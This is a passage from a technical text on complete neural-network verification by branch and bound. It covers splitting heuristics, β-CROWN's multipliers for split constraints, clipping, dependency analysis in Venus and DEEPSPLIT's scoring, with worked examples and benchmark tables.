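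An uneven split can still be useful. If the first child closes at once and the second has a much better bound than the parent, the search has made progress without increasing the number of open subproblems. The split is wasteful when the second child gains little. Rules for choosing a neuron are therefore often based on both children. De Palma and colleagues try a few candidate splits and choose the one whose worse child has the highest bound. One of Davis and colleagues' scores is 2.3 for a split that fixes five other neurons in each child, but only 0.8 for a split that fixes nine in one child and one in the other.

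### Using the false counterexample to choose a split

The condition for a useless split suggests that a verifier should check the relaxation's false counterexample before choosing a neuron. The directional relaxation method of Li and colleagues does this by scoring each neuron as its coefficient times the upper-side error at the counterexample.

To be practical, the method must find a false counterexample for every subproblem with very little computation. Solving an LP would produce one, but LP solvers typically run on CPUs, while the verifier bounds thousands of subproblems in parallel on a GPU. An adversarial attack would be faster, but a failed attack returns an input that satisfies the specification, which does not show where the relaxation is inaccurate.

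Li and colleagues instead reuse the linear function of the inputs that bound propagation produced. They find the corner of the input box where this function is smallest and measure each neuron's error there.

This corner can differ from the point where the LP has its minimum. In the example network, the only corners are x = −1 and x = 1. At either one, z₁ and z₂ are at the ends of their intervals, where both triangles are exact. Neurons 1 and 2 would therefore both score zero for the lower bound on a − b, although the LP's minimum at x = 0 identifies neuron 2. This case is extreme because the network has a single input. With thousands of inputs, a corner puts a first-layer neuron at the end of its interval only if the corner matches the signs of all the neuron's weights.

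Li and colleagues built the method into α,β-CROWN and compared it with two other rules. Bunel and colleagues' fast rule estimates the benefit of each split from the current bounds. De Palma and colleagues' rule computes bounds for both children of each candidate split. The table gives the mean number of branches and, in brackets, the mean time per problem in seconds.

| Network | Bunel and colleagues | Li and colleagues | De Palma and colleagues |
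|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1,699 (9.8) | 8 (7.1) | 6 (10.3) |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 33,533 (25.2) | 52,884 (30.9) | 19,768 (19.6) |
| CIFAR-10, base | 63,474 (40.7) | 48,757 (29.4) | 34,936 (26.1) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 911 (8.5) | 996 (9.6) | 651 (8.4) |

The directional rule did far better than the fast rule on the deep network, moderately better on the base network and somewhat worse on the other two. Trying out the splits always led to the fewest branches. It was also faster on average on every network except the deep one, where problems needed so few branches that the trials took more time than they saved.

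These averages depend heavily on a few hard problems. The median number of branches was at most 52 for every rule and network, and on the MNIST network it was 0 for all three rules. The directional rule had the lowest median time on all three CIFAR-10 networks and tied with the fast rule on MNIST.

Li and colleagues also replaced parts of their score to see which ones mattered. In one version, they took the coefficient from the gradient of the real network instead of from the relaxation. The mean number of branches rose from 8 to 310,939 on the deep network and from 52,884 to 695,209 on the wide one. The gradient through a neuron is zero wherever the neuron is inactive in the real network, even if the relaxation gives it a positive output. This is the case for neuron 2 in the example at x = 0. Small changes in z₂ there don't affect the real network's output, but the error at neuron 2 keeps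 the bound on a − b low.

The exact location of the false counterexample mattered less. Measuring each neuron's error at the centre of the input region instead raised the mean number of branches only from 8 to 11 on the deep network and from 52,884 to 79,847 on the wide one. A version that used no location, only the height of the triangle's upper side at z = 0, averaged 11,385 branches on the deep network and 96,097 on the wide one, but its median on the wide network was 3, slightly below the full method's 4. So for a typical problem, the side of the triangle the bound uses and the strength of the neuron's effect on the bound were about as useful as the location where the relaxation fails. The location helped mainly on the few problems with very large trees.

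## Making the bounds respect the split

An LP uses both the equation and the inequality that a phase split adds to a child. Plain bound propagation uses only the equation, so a child's bound can be lower than its parent's even though the child covers fewer inputs. β-CROWN (Wang and colleagues, 2021) corrects this by giving each split constraint an adjustable weight. It can match the LP's bound without an LP solver.

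### Where the half-space gets lost

An LP solver works from a list of linear constraints in which every pre-activation is a variable. The split adds the constraint z ≥ 0 to this list, and the solver minimizes y over the points that satisfy every constraint.

Bound propagation does not keep such a list. Its last step minimises a single linear expression over the input box. A neuron's interval [l, u] only determines which lines were used to build that expression, so the minimum can occur at an input where z lies outside the interval.

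Fast-and-Complete, the 2020 verifier of Xu and colleagues, loses the split constraint. Like the verifier of Bunel and colleagues, it makes the ReLU linear by setting l or u to 0, but the final minimisation still runs over the parent's whole input box.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each in [−1, 1]. Splitting one neuron imposes x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, and another neuron has the pre-activation x₁ + x₂. Bound propagation gives this second neuron the interval [−2, 2] and cannot take the constraint into account. The interval is still exact here, because the constraint cuts the input square along the diagonal x₁ = x₂, where x₁ + x₂ reaches both of its extremes.

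Ignoring the constraint x₁ ≥ x₂ loosens the lower bound on 2x₁ − x₂. The minimum over the whole square is −3, at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, but this point violates the constraint. Wherever x₁ ≥ x₂, the expression is at least x₁, so it cannot fall below −1.

### A child with a worse bound than its parent

In the example network, bound propagation gives a − b a lower bound of −0.25 − |α − 0.25| before any split, which is −0.25 at the best slope α. Now suppose the verifier splits neuron 1 but leaves neuron 2's interval unchanged, so it still replaces b with 0.25x + 0.25.

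In the inactive child, a = 0 and the expression becomes −0.25x − 0.25. Its minimum over [−1, 1] is −0.5, at x = 1. In the active child, a = x and the expression becomes 0.75x − 0.25, with a minimum of −1 at x = −1. Both bounds are worse than the parent's, and both minima occur at inputs that belong to the other child.

Choosing slopes of 0 and 1 in the parent would give the same two values. If we ignore the split constraint, the split here only removes the choice of slope.

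Branch and bound normally relies on the opposite behaviour, which De Palma and colleagues describe as a guarantee that a subproblem's bound is at least as tight as its parent's. Keeping the parent's bound restores the guarantee, but here leaves two subproblems no closer to a proof. Plain bound propagation can also miss contradictions between splits, so Fast-and-Complete calls an LP solver when its own bounds stop improving.

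### Adding a multiplier

The remedy is a standard technique from optimisation, the Lagrange multiplier. Instead of enforcing a constraint, the method adds a penalty for violating it.

For 2x₁ − x₂ with x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, choose any number β ≥ 0 and subtract β(x₁ − x₂). Wherever the constraint holds, this subtracts something that is zero or positive, so the new expression is never larger than the old one. Its minimum over the whole square is therefore a valid lower bound for the part of the square that matters. The new expression is (2 − β)x₁ + (β − 1)x₂, and its minimum is

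−|2 − β| − |β − 1|.

With β = 0 this is −3, the bound that ignores the constraint. Any β between 1 and 2 gives −1, which is exact.

β-CROWN does the same at every layer during the backward pass. Suppose the pass has reached the outputs v of some layer, so that y ≥ Av + constant, where the row vector A holds one coefficient per neuron. The usual step replaces each ReLU with a line and gives

y ≥ ADz + constant.

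D is a diagonal matrix of slopes. The slope is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, whether the neuron is stable or the search has split it. For an undecided neuron, the slope is that of the triangle's upper side, u/(u − l), if the neuron's coefficient in A is negative, and α otherwise.

The method introduces a second diagonal matrix, S, which records the splits. Its diagonal entry is −1 for a neuron split to active (z ≥ 0), +1 for one split to inactive (z ≤ 0), and 0 for an unsplit neuron. Each split neuron also gets a multiplier β ≥ 0. The method then adds βᵀSz, the sum of −βz over the neurons split to active and +βz over those split to inactive. Every term is zero or negative at a point that satisfies the split constraints.

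In principle, this penalty can enforce the constraints exactly if β can be arbitrarily large. The largest possible penalty term is 0 at a point that satisfies all the constraints, but the term grows without limit with β at a point that violates one. The constrained minimum is therefore found by maximizing the penalized objective over β at each point, then taking the minimum over all points.

That order is impractical because it requires a separate β for every point. β-CROWN instead chooses β first and then minimises over all points. By weak duality, a maximum of minima never exceeds the corresponding minimum of maxima, so the result may be lower but is still a valid lower bound.

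The pass then continues to the previous layer. If W is the weight matrix that produces z from that layer's outputs v′, substituting z gives v′ the coefficients

(AD + βᵀS)W.

These replace A, and the method repeats the three steps, swapping the minimum and maximum at each layer. The multipliers also affect which lines it chooses in earlier layers, because that choice depends on the signs of the new coefficients.

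When only the inputs remain, the bound has the form (a + Pβ)ᵀx + qᵀβ + c. Here β contains the multipliers from all layers, and a, P, q and c come from the weights, biases and lines. For a box with centre x₀ in which every input can vary by ε in either direction, the minimum over x has a closed form:

(a + Pβ)ᵀx₀ − ε‖a + Pβ‖₁ + qᵀβ + c.

The term ‖a + Pβ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the input coefficients. It appears because each input moves to whichever end of its range lowers the expression.

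Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, because the argument never requires the best β. The verifier can therefore improve β by gradient ascent, as it does the slopes. Wang and colleagues used 20 steps. For fixed slopes, the bound is concave in β, so the ascent cannot get stuck at a worse local maximum. Setting β = 0 removes the additional terms and recovers the old method. The new method adds only one term to the backward pass at each ReLU layer, so a program that already implements CROWN needs little change.

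### The example with multipliers

In the inactive child of neuron 1, the split constraint is x ≤ 0. Adding βx to −0.25x − 0.25 gives (β − 0.25)x − 0.25, whose minimum over [−1, 1] is −0.25 − |β − 0.25|. In the active child, subtracting βx from 0.75x − 0.25 gives a minimum of −0.25 − |0.75 − β|. Setting β to 0.25 in the inactive child and 0.75 in the active child restores both bounds to −0.25.

| Treatment of the split | Inactive child | Active child |
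|---|---|---|
| Constraint ignored | −0.5 | −1 |
| Constraint with the best multiplier | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Best multiplier and new interval for neuron 2 | 0 | 0 |

The formula for the inactive child is the parent's formula with β in place of α, and the formula for the active child has 1 − β in place of α. The multiplier thus restores the choice of slope that the split removed. This works for any neuron whose output has a positive coefficient. The inactive child can reproduce any slope of at least 0 and the active child any slope of at most 1, so both can reproduce any slope the parent might have used.

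The best multiplier also measures how quickly the bound falls as the constraint loosens. If the inactive child's constraint were x ≤ 0.1 instead of x ≤ 0, its bound would fall by 0.25 × 0.1. Loosening the active child's constraint by the same amount would lower its bound three times as much.

The remaining error comes from neuron 2, so neither child improves on the parent. If the verifier also recomputes that neuron's interval, it finds that neuron 2 is always inactive when x ≤ 0, so a − b is exactly 0 there. When x ≥ 0, the interval shrinks to [−0.5, 0.5] and the upper line becomes b ≤ 0.5x. Then a − b ≥ 0.5x, and a multiplier of 0.5 gives a lower bound of 0. Without the multiplier, the bound would still be −0.5, the minimum of 0.5x over the original input range.

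### Why the best multipliers match the LP

Wang and colleagues also derived β-CROWN from the LP itself. Every LP has a dual problem, which is to choose a multiplier for each constraint so that the resulting lower bound on the LP's minimum is as high as possible. If the LP has a solution, the highest such bound equals the minimum.

In the dual of a child's LP, β consists of the multipliers for the split constraints. The slopes α also come from dual multipliers. If μ and γ are the multipliers for the triangle's two lower sides, v ≥ 0 and v ≥ z, then α = γ/(μ + γ), which is the second side's share of the total. Wang and colleagues conclude that β-CROWN gives the LP's value when α and β are optimal and the intermediate bounds are fixed.

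This can fail if another method has supplied an interval tighter than the relaxation implies. Suppose another method showed that z₃ in the example network is at most 0.6, so that neuron 3 had the interval [−0.15, 0.6]. Two sides of its triangle, h ≥ z₃ and h ≤ 0.8(z₃ + 0.15), meet at z₃ = 0.6 and exclude any larger value, so the LP proves y ≥ 0.1. Bound propagation uses only the upper side. It again uses the interval to draw the line but doesn't enforce the interval itself, so z₃ can rise to 0.85 and even the best slopes give only y ≥ −0.1.

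Like slopes, multipliers can tighten the intermediate bounds, and β-CROWN may then give a tighter bound than the LP. Giving each hidden neuron's bounds their own slopes and multipliers would take on the order of L²d² variables in a network with L layers of d neurons. Wang and colleagues reduced this to L²d by sharing the variables among the neurons of a layer. The combined problem is no longer concave, but any values within the allowed ranges still give a sound bound. In practice, Wang and colleagues, like De Palma and colleagues, found it better to leave the other neurons' intervals unchanged after each split.

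The Lagrangian decomposition of De Palma and colleagues also respects split constraints without an LP solver. It solves the problem layer by layer and uses multipliers to make neighbouring layers agree. Its relaxation keeps each pre-activation within [l, u], so setting u to 0 imposes z ≤ 0. It reaches the same value as the LP if run to convergence, but Wang and colleagues say this typically takes hundreds of iterations. On 100 problems for a CIFAR-10 network, the decomposition timed out on 7% and β-CROWN on 3% when both used De Palma and colleagues' branching rule.

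### How much the constraints helped in 2021

That network, called Base, has 3,172 ReLUs. The table compares three verifiers on the same 100 problems, each with a one-hour limit. All three choose splits using the fast rule from Bunel and colleagues.

| Verifier | Method of bounding | Timeouts | Mean time (s) | Mean branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunel and colleagues | LP | 36% | 2,368 | 1,021 |
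| Fast-and-Complete | Bound propagation without split constraints | 17% | 695 | 119,523 |
| β-CROWN | Bound propagation with split constraints | 6% | 226 | 509,609 |

The LP verifier respects every split constraint, but it is so slow that it examined only about a thousand branches per problem. β-CROWN examined the most, partly because the averages include problems that ran for the full hour, and a faster verifier examines more branches in that time. On the Deep network, where almost every problem finished, β-CROWN needed an average of 205 branches, compared with 2,455 for Fast-and-Complete.

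The split constraints account for only part of the drop from 17% to 6%. The Fast-and-Complete results came from Xu and colleagues, who developed it. In their 2020 paper, they used a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, processed up to 400 subproblems of this network at once and took 10 gradient steps per batch. For β-CROWN, Wang and colleagues used a newer RTX 3090, batches of 1,024 and 20 steps. β-CROWN also has more slopes to adjust, because Fast-and-Complete uses one shared set for all the intermediate bounds and the output bound.

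In further experiments, Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN with De Palma and colleagues' branching rule, and it timed out on 3% of the Base problems. On a single CPU core it still timed out on only 4%, so the newer graphics card probably explains little of the gap to 17%. They then tried versions that did not optimise α, did not optimise β, or did not optimise the intermediate bounds together with the output bound. Optimising β helped more than optimising α, but no version timed out on more than 6%. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the other differences, unless split constraints matter much more with the older branching rule.

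Wang and colleagues made a closer comparison by running the β-CROWN program with β switched off to imitate Fast-and-Complete. They tested both versions on 200 images for each of seven networks, stopping after three minutes. The full β-CROWN verified more images on six of the networks and the same number on the seventh. The share of images verified rose most on a CIFAR-10 network, from 33.0% to 41.5%, and rose from 66.0% to 70.5% on the one MNIST network. Even this comparison may not isolate the effect of β, since the original Fast-and-Complete used the older branching rule.

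### How recent verifiers encode splits

β-CROWN was still part of α,β-CROWN when that tool won the 2025 competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reproduce its developers' description, which names β-CROWN as the way the tool puts split constraints into bound propagation. For smaller networks it can instead use a mixed-integer solver, which handles the constraints itself.

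Other tools in the 2025 competition represent sets of values differently. NNV and nnenum, which came fifth and sixth, use star sets. A star set is the image of a polytope under a linear map, so a split can add an inequality to the polytope, and an LP can then compute bounds that respect it. PyRAT and CORA, which came third and fourth, use zonotopes, which are images of boxes. A zonotope has the same limitation as the input box in bound propagation, because cutting it with a half-space generally leaves a shape that is not a zonotope. The runner-up, NeuralSAT, combines a logic solver with approximate bounds and uses Gurobi for its LPs.

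The main change to α,β-CROWN in 2025 was to use split constraints to tighten intermediate bounds as well as the output bound. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Clip-and-Verify* that existing implementations apply these constraints only to the output bound and leave the intermediate bounds as they were before the search. Their method turns each split constraint into a condition on the inputs, which it can use to tighten the bounds of any neuron.

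To do this, it reuses linear bounds the verifier computed earlier. If bound propagation has shown that z is at most gᵀx + h, then every input with z ≥ 0 must satisfy gᵀx + h ≥ 0. For a first-layer neuron, this inequality is the split constraint itself. For a deeper neuron it is weaker, because some inputs that satisfy it may still make z negative. If no input in the box satisfies the inequality, the verifier can discard the subproblem immediately.

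The faster version, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box to the smallest one that contains every input satisfying the condition. In the active child of neuron 1, it reduces [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. The minimum of 0.75x − 0.25 is then −0.25, the same as with the best multiplier. But a box only roughly approximates a sloping constraint. For example, the condition x₁ ≥ x₂ does not shrink the square, because each input can still take any value from −1 to 1.

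Complete clipping keeps the sloping constraint and uses a multiplier β to bound one neuron at a time. With a single constraint, the bound is a concave, piecewise linear function of β, and its slope changes only where the coefficient of some input passes through 0. For 2x₁ − x₂ with x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, this happens at β = 1 and β = 2. The method sorts these breakpoints to find the exact maximum without gradient steps, in O(n log n) time for n inputs. If there are several constraints, it adjusts their multipliers one at a time.

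In a test by Zhou and colleagues, one round of these adjustments took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor. Gurobi, limited to 10 iterations, took 2.47 seconds and had similar accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues also ran β-CROWN with and without clipping on the same hardware, using four competition benchmarks where the search splits ReLUs. The last column gives the maximum number of problems any verifier could have proved.

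| Benchmark | Verified by β-CROWN | With clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 22 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 60 | 63 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 126 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 140 | 157 |

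## How one split settles other neurons

Clipping narrows the intervals of neurons that the search has not split. It helps most when an interval stops crossing 0, because the neuron is then stable and the search never has to split it in that subproblem or any below it. Each neuron that becomes stable halves the number of activation patterns left in the subproblem. One split can settle many neurons, but the verifier has to recompute their intervals to detect this, and in a large network that can take much longer than bounding the output.

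### Where a split narrows other intervals

A split adds an equation that sets the neuron's output v to exactly 0 or z, so the neuron's error no longer widens the intervals of later neurons. Their triangles shrink, which reduces the error passed to the layers after them.

The split constraint can also settle neurons in the same layer, because it rules out some values of the inputs they share with the split neuron. The equation does not affect these neurons, since they do not receive v. In the small network of Swisa and Katz, with x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [0, 1], the two hidden neurons have pre-activations 2x₁ and x₁ − x₂. If the first neuron is inactive, x₁ is at most 0, so x₁ − x₂ cannot be positive and the second neuron is inactive too.

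Swisa and Katz add that splitting the second neuron first would leave the first neuron's phase open in both cases. This is true when the second neuron is inactive, but when it is active, x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0, so the first neuron must also be active. Likewise, if the first neuron is inactive, the second must be too. Both implications hold because no input makes 2x₁ negative and x₁ − x₂ positive.

Each first-layer neuron changes phase along a flat surface in the input region. If two of these surfaces cross inside the region, they cut it into four parts, one for each combination of phases. If they do not cross, they cut it into only three parts. One combination is then missing, so one phase of each neuron determines the phase of the other. Parallel surfaces never cross, so two neurons with proportional weights always constrain each other in this way.

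A split can also restrict neurons in earlier layers. Suppose a neuron computes z = p − q − 0.5, where p and q are outputs of two earlier ReLUs. If the search makes this neuron active, p must be at least 0.5 because q cannot be negative, so the neuron that outputs p is also active. The same reasoning can continue back to the inputs and exclude part of the input region, which may then narrow the interval of any neuron in the network.

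### Completing the example proof

Before any split, z₃ in the example network has the interval [−0.15, 0.85], and y has a lower bound of −0.15. Suppose the verifier splits neuron 2 and bounds each child with an LP, but keeps neuron 1's interval at [−1, 1].

In the inactive child, b = 0 and z₃ = a + 0.1. Since a cannot be negative, z₃ is at least 0.1. In the active child, z₃ = a − x + 0.6, and a is at least x, so z₃ is at least 0.6. Neuron 3 is therefore active in both children, although the search never split it.

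The bound on y stays at −0.15 because it depends on the upper bound on z₃, which is still 0.85. The parent's false counterexample has x = 0.5, where z₂ = 0, so it satisfies both split constraints. At that point neuron 1's triangle still allows a = 0.75, although the true value is 0.5.

Recomputing neuron 1's interval removes this error. The constraint z₂ ≤ 0 means x ≤ 0.5, and z₂ ≥ 0 means x ≥ 0.5. Since z₁ = x, neuron 1's interval becomes [−1, 0.5] in the inactive child and [0.5, 1] in the active one.

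| | Inactive child | Active child |
|---|---|---|
| z₃ with neuron 1's old interval | [0.1, 0.85] | [0.6, 0.85] |
| Lower bound on y | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Refreshed interval for z₁ | [−1, 0.5] | [0.5, 1] |
| z₃ with the refreshed interval | [0.1, 0.6] | exactly 0.6 |
| Lower bound on y | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the active child, neuron 1 is stable, so a = x and y is 0.1 for every input. In the inactive child, neuron 1 is still unstable, but the upper side of its triangle is now a ≤ (x + 1)/3. The largest a this allows is 0.5, at x = 0.5, where the triangle is exact. Both children have a positive bound, so the proof is complete with two leaves.

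A verifier that recomputes intervals only in the layers after the split would have settled neuron 3. It would have kept neuron 1's old interval, because neurons 1 and 2 are in the same layer, and so would have had to split again.

Few papers report how many neurons a split settles in real networks. Katz and colleagues observed that splitting about a tenth of the neurons often settled all the others. That gives a rough upper limit of nine neurons settled per split on average, since some were presumably stable from the start. Their networks had only five inputs, so a single constraint could exclude a large part of the input region.

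### The price of refreshing every interval

Bunel and colleagues tested whether getting the tightest intervals justifies solving two LPs per neuron in every subproblem. Their verifier, reluBaB, uses LPs to refresh all intermediate bounds after each split. It deliberately uses a simple splitting rule, choosing the first unstable neuron in the first layer that has one. Ehlers's tool Planet uses the same triangle relaxation and the same kind of split, but builds the relaxation once and keeps it.

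On 20 of the ACAS Xu properties, reluBaB averaged 1.69 seconds per subproblem and Planet averaged 0.0015 seconds. Even so, reluBaB clearly outperformed Planet on the full set of 188. On the properties where reluBaB finished first, it must have needed roughly a thousandth as many subproblems as Planet. The comparison is imperfect because reluBaB used Gurobi for its LPs and Planet used a solver that is probably slower.

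The ranking reversed on a shallower network that predicts vehicle collisions, where most tools settled all 500 properties in about 10 seconds but reluBaB was much slower. Bunel and colleagues also found that rebuilding the relaxation tightens the output bound more in deeper networks, where loose intervals compound over more layers.

The approach was too slow for a convolutional MNIST network with 1,226 ReLUs. A single LP took 0.17 seconds, so solving two for every ReLU could take up to seven minutes per subproblem. Within 100 seconds, reluBaB solved none of the problems that a mixed-integer solver could finish in that time. Planet and Reluplex also solved none, so avoiding the refresh was not enough.

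BaBSR, the version that did well, uses Bunel and colleagues' fast splitting rule. It updates each neuron's interval using both interval arithmetic and a quick form of bound propagation, keeps the tighter result, and solves an LP only for the output. Its intervals are looser than reluBaB's, but it can examine many more subproblems.

Bunel and colleagues also tested 81 problems on small networks in which the neurons of each layer have highly correlated weights, so splitting one neuron strongly affects its neighbours. BaBSR did badly, which they attribute to its splitting score, because the score is calculated as if the other neurons' intervals stayed the same. ReluBaB also did badly because it was slow. A compromise that recomputed one layer's intervals with LPs and the rest with the quick methods beat both, but a mixed-integer solver beat all three.

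How much to refresh therefore depends on the network, though De Palma et al. and Wang et al. later got better results without refreshing at all.

### Looking for phases that imply each other

A verifier can search for pairs of neurons in which one neuron's phase forces the other's, instead of recomputing every interval after every split. Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues call this relationship a dependency in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (2020). Their verifier, Venus, finds dependencies within a layer and between neighbouring layers.

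Suppose a neuron with upper bound u feeds a neuron in the next layer through weight w, and interval arithmetic gives the later neuron the interval [l′, u′]. If the earlier neuron is inactive, it contributes 0 to the later one. If w is positive, the later neuron's upper bound then falls to u′ − wu, and the neuron is inactive if this is at most 0. If w is negative, its lower bound rises to l′ − wu, and the neuron is active if this is at least 0.

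In Botoeva and colleagues' example, a later neuron has a pre-activation between −1 and 2 and subtracts the output of an earlier neuron, which can be as high as 1. Making the earlier neuron inactive raises the later neuron's lower bound from −1 to 0, so the later neuron becomes active. Likewise, if the later neuron's pre-activation is negative, the earlier neuron must be active.

Making a neuron active can settle a later one, but this test never detects it. Interval arithmetic lets an active neuron output anything from 0 to u, the same range as before the split. In the example network, it gives z₃ a lower bound of −0.4. Making neuron 2 inactive raises this bound to 0.1 and settles neuron 3, but making neuron 2 active leaves it at −0.4. Only a method that keeps track of b = x − 0.5 finds the true lower bound in the active case, 0.6, which also settles neuron 3.

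Venus checks whether the surfaces where two neurons in the same layer change phase can cross. It sets one neuron's pre-activation to 0 and computes the range of the other's, then repeats this with the neurons swapped. If both ranges exclude 0, their signs determine which of the four phase combinations is impossible. For neurons 1 and 2 in the example network, z₂ is −0.5 where z₁ = 0, and z₁ is 0.5 where z₂ = 0. Neuron 1 therefore can't be inactive while neuron 2 is active, which is why the child with neuron 2 active settled neuron 1. Each dependency of this kind excludes a quarter of all activation patterns.

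At the start of a search, most intervals are wide, so one neuron's phase rarely decides another's. Venus therefore repeats the dependency analysis during the search. It takes the phases that the mixed-integer solver has chosen so far, recomputes the bounds of the remaining neurons, and gives the solver each dependency it finds as a linear constraint on the phase indicators. For example, if one neuron being inactive forces a second to be inactive, the constraint is that the second neuron's indicator is at most the first's. Each constraint applies only in the part of the search tree where the chosen phases hold.

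The analysis compares every pair of unstable neurons in a layer or in neighbouring layers, so its running time grows with the square of the layer size. Botoeva and colleagues got the best results by running it on only about one in 4,000 to 7,000 of the occasions when Venus could intervene in the solver's run.

The benefit was measured on 100 robustness questions about an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 512 neurons. The averages cover only the images that every version solved.

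| Dependencies used | Solved | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 38.2 |
| Within a layer | 98 | 33.0 |
| Between layers | 99 | 30.1 |
| Both | 98 | 25.8 |

Using both kinds of dependency reduced the average time by about a third but did not solve more problems. For ACAS Xu, Botoeva and colleagues switched the analysis off and relied mainly on halving input ranges. A later version of Venus also uses dependencies to choose its splits. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), this version divides the problem into subproblems that need fewer whole-number variables.

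### Predicting the effect on later layers

A dependency either settles a neuron or has no effect. But many splits narrow the intervals of a large number of neurons without settling any of them, and this can still improve the output bound considerably. *DEEPSPLIT* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2021) estimates this improvement before choosing a neuron to split.

Henriksen and Lomuscio's verifier represents each pre-activation as a linear expression in the inputs plus a separate error term for every earlier unstable neuron. These terms measure how much each neuron's relaxation widens each later interval. Splitting a neuron sets its terms to 0, which they call the direct effect. The indirect effect is that later neurons have narrower intervals and therefore smaller errors.

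The score of a neuron n combines the two:

s(n) = d(n) + Σ r(n, m) s(m).

d(n) is the amount by which n's error loosens the output bound, and the sum runs over all neurons m in later hidden layers. r(n, m) estimates the fraction of m's error that splitting n would remove. It equals the error that n contributes at m, divided by the endpoint of m's interval that this error pushes outward. Neurons in the last hidden layer have only a direct effect, so the calculation starts there and works backward.

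For example, suppose m has the interval [−2, 4] and n's error accounts for 0.5 of the 2 units between −2 and 0. Then r(n, m) is 0.25, and n receives a quarter of m's score. If n's error accounted for all 2 units, splitting n would settle m, and n would receive the full score. When n's error accounts for only part of the distance, the estimate is slightly too high. Here, raising the lower bound from −2 to −1.5 reduces the greatest error of m's triangle from 1.33 to 1.09, or by 18% rather than 25%.

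With the indirect term, the verifier needed far fewer branches and much less time on an MNIST network with two hidden layers. Using the full score, it solved 75 problems with a mean of 8,643 branches. Using the direct effect alone, it solved the same number but needed 174,040 branches and took almost 14 times as long.

The score ignores neurons in the same layer and in earlier layers, and after a split DEEPSPLIT recomputes intervals only for later layers. DEEPSPLIT also uses the split constraints in an LP that searches for possible counterexamples. Beyond the first layer, a neuron's z depends on the errors of earlier neurons as well as on the inputs, so its split constraint has to allow for those errors. Henriksen and Lomuscio's previous verifier used the worst-case value of every error separately in each constraint. DEEPSPLIT gives each error one variable shared by all the constraints, so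 the error has the same value in each of them. Switching DEEPSPLIT back to the worst-case method raised the mean number of branches from 8,643 to 82,966.

### Refreshing intervals by shrinking the input region

The clipping methods of Zhou and colleagues make it practical to update neurons' intervals in every subproblem. Most of the computation in bound propagation goes into deriving the linear functions of the inputs that bound each neuron. Relaxed clipping stores these functions at the start of the search, then only recomputes their minima and maxima after shrinking the input box.

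On a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, 800 to 1,600 of them unstable, a full refresh could take 10 seconds per subproblem, while reusing the stored functions took 0.3 seconds.

The stored functions still contain the triangles from before the split, so this method does not use the exact values that later layers receive. In the example network, the best stored lower bound on z₃ is the constant −0.15, so a smaller range for x cannot raise it. Clipping therefore narrows neuron 1's interval but leaves neuron 3 unstable, while refreshing only later layers does the reverse. The proof still succeeds because a new pass from the output uses the exact b and neuron 1's new interval, which limits z₃ to 0.6. Neuron 3's old triangle then allows h to reach about 0.64, so y is at least 0.06 in both children.

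Zhou and colleagues give an example in which clipping does settle a neighbouring neuron. Its inputs are x₁ in [−1, 2] and x₂ in [−2, 1], and its two hidden neurons have the pre-activations

z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7,

with the intervals [−2, 22] and [−13, 5]. Making the first neuron inactive requires 7x₂ ≥ x₁ + 6. Since x₁ is at least −1, x₂ must be at least 5/7, and since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ must be at most 1. Over this smaller box, z₂ is at most about −2.7, so the second neuron is inactive as well. Complete clipping gives the exact maximum of −3.

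The box shrinks this much only because there are two inputs. When a first-layer neuron with lower bound l becomes inactive, the constraint shortens an input's range only if that input alone can change z by more than −l. Otherwise the input can still take any value in its range, because the other inputs can keep z at or below 0. In the example, −l is 2, and x₁ can change z₁ by 3 and x₂ by 21, so both ranges shrink. In an image classifier with thousands of inputs, one pixel usually accounts for a tiny part of z's range, so the box will often stay the same unless l is very close to 0.

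Complete clipping does not have this problem. It uses all the constraints on the path from the root, so the intervals can keep narrowing as the search goes deeper. Zhou and colleagues used it on the competition benchmarks that split ReLUs. Because it treats neurons one at a time, they applied it only to those that matter most according to the score used in Bunel and colleagues' fast splitting rule.

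Zhou and colleagues also added clipping to β-CROWN on seven smaller networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. With clipping, β-CROWN verified more images on four of them and the same number on the other three. The largest gain was on the MNIST network, from 71% to 74% of images. The average time per verified image fell on six of the seven, in one case from 5.3 to 1.4 seconds. Their most striking result, a 96% reduction in subproblems, comes from a control benchmark where the search halves input ranges instead of splitting phases.

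## Why phase splitting ends, and what can prevent it

The search ends because a network has finitely many neurons and each split permanently fixes the phase of one of them. Recomputing intervals can shrink the search tree, but the search would end without it. To end with an answer, the verifier must also be able to decide every subproblem in which every phase is fixed, which plain bound propagation can't always do.

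### Counting the splits

Suppose k neurons are unstable under the first intermediate bounds. The others are stable and remain so throughout the search, because a bound that holds for every input in the region also holds in every subproblem.

When the search splits an unstable neuron, each child gains a constraint that fixes the neuron's phase, and every subproblem below that child inherits the constraint. This means no path from the root splits the same neuron twice, so a path contains at most k splits. Each split creates two children, so the tree has at most 2ᵏ leaves and 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 subproblems in total.

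When a verifier recomputes its bounds with CROWN, the new bounds can be looser than the old ones, so the interval of a neuron that was already stable might cross 0 again. To prevent this, the verifier needs to keep the tighter of the old and new bounds.

The search tree is finite whichever neuron the search picks and whatever order it visits subproblems in, though a poor choice can make the tree much larger. The work on each subproblem must also end. Reluplex ensures this by limiting its repairs. An LP solver finishes in finitely many steps, and gradient ascent can stop after a fixed number.

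### What an LP finds at a full leaf

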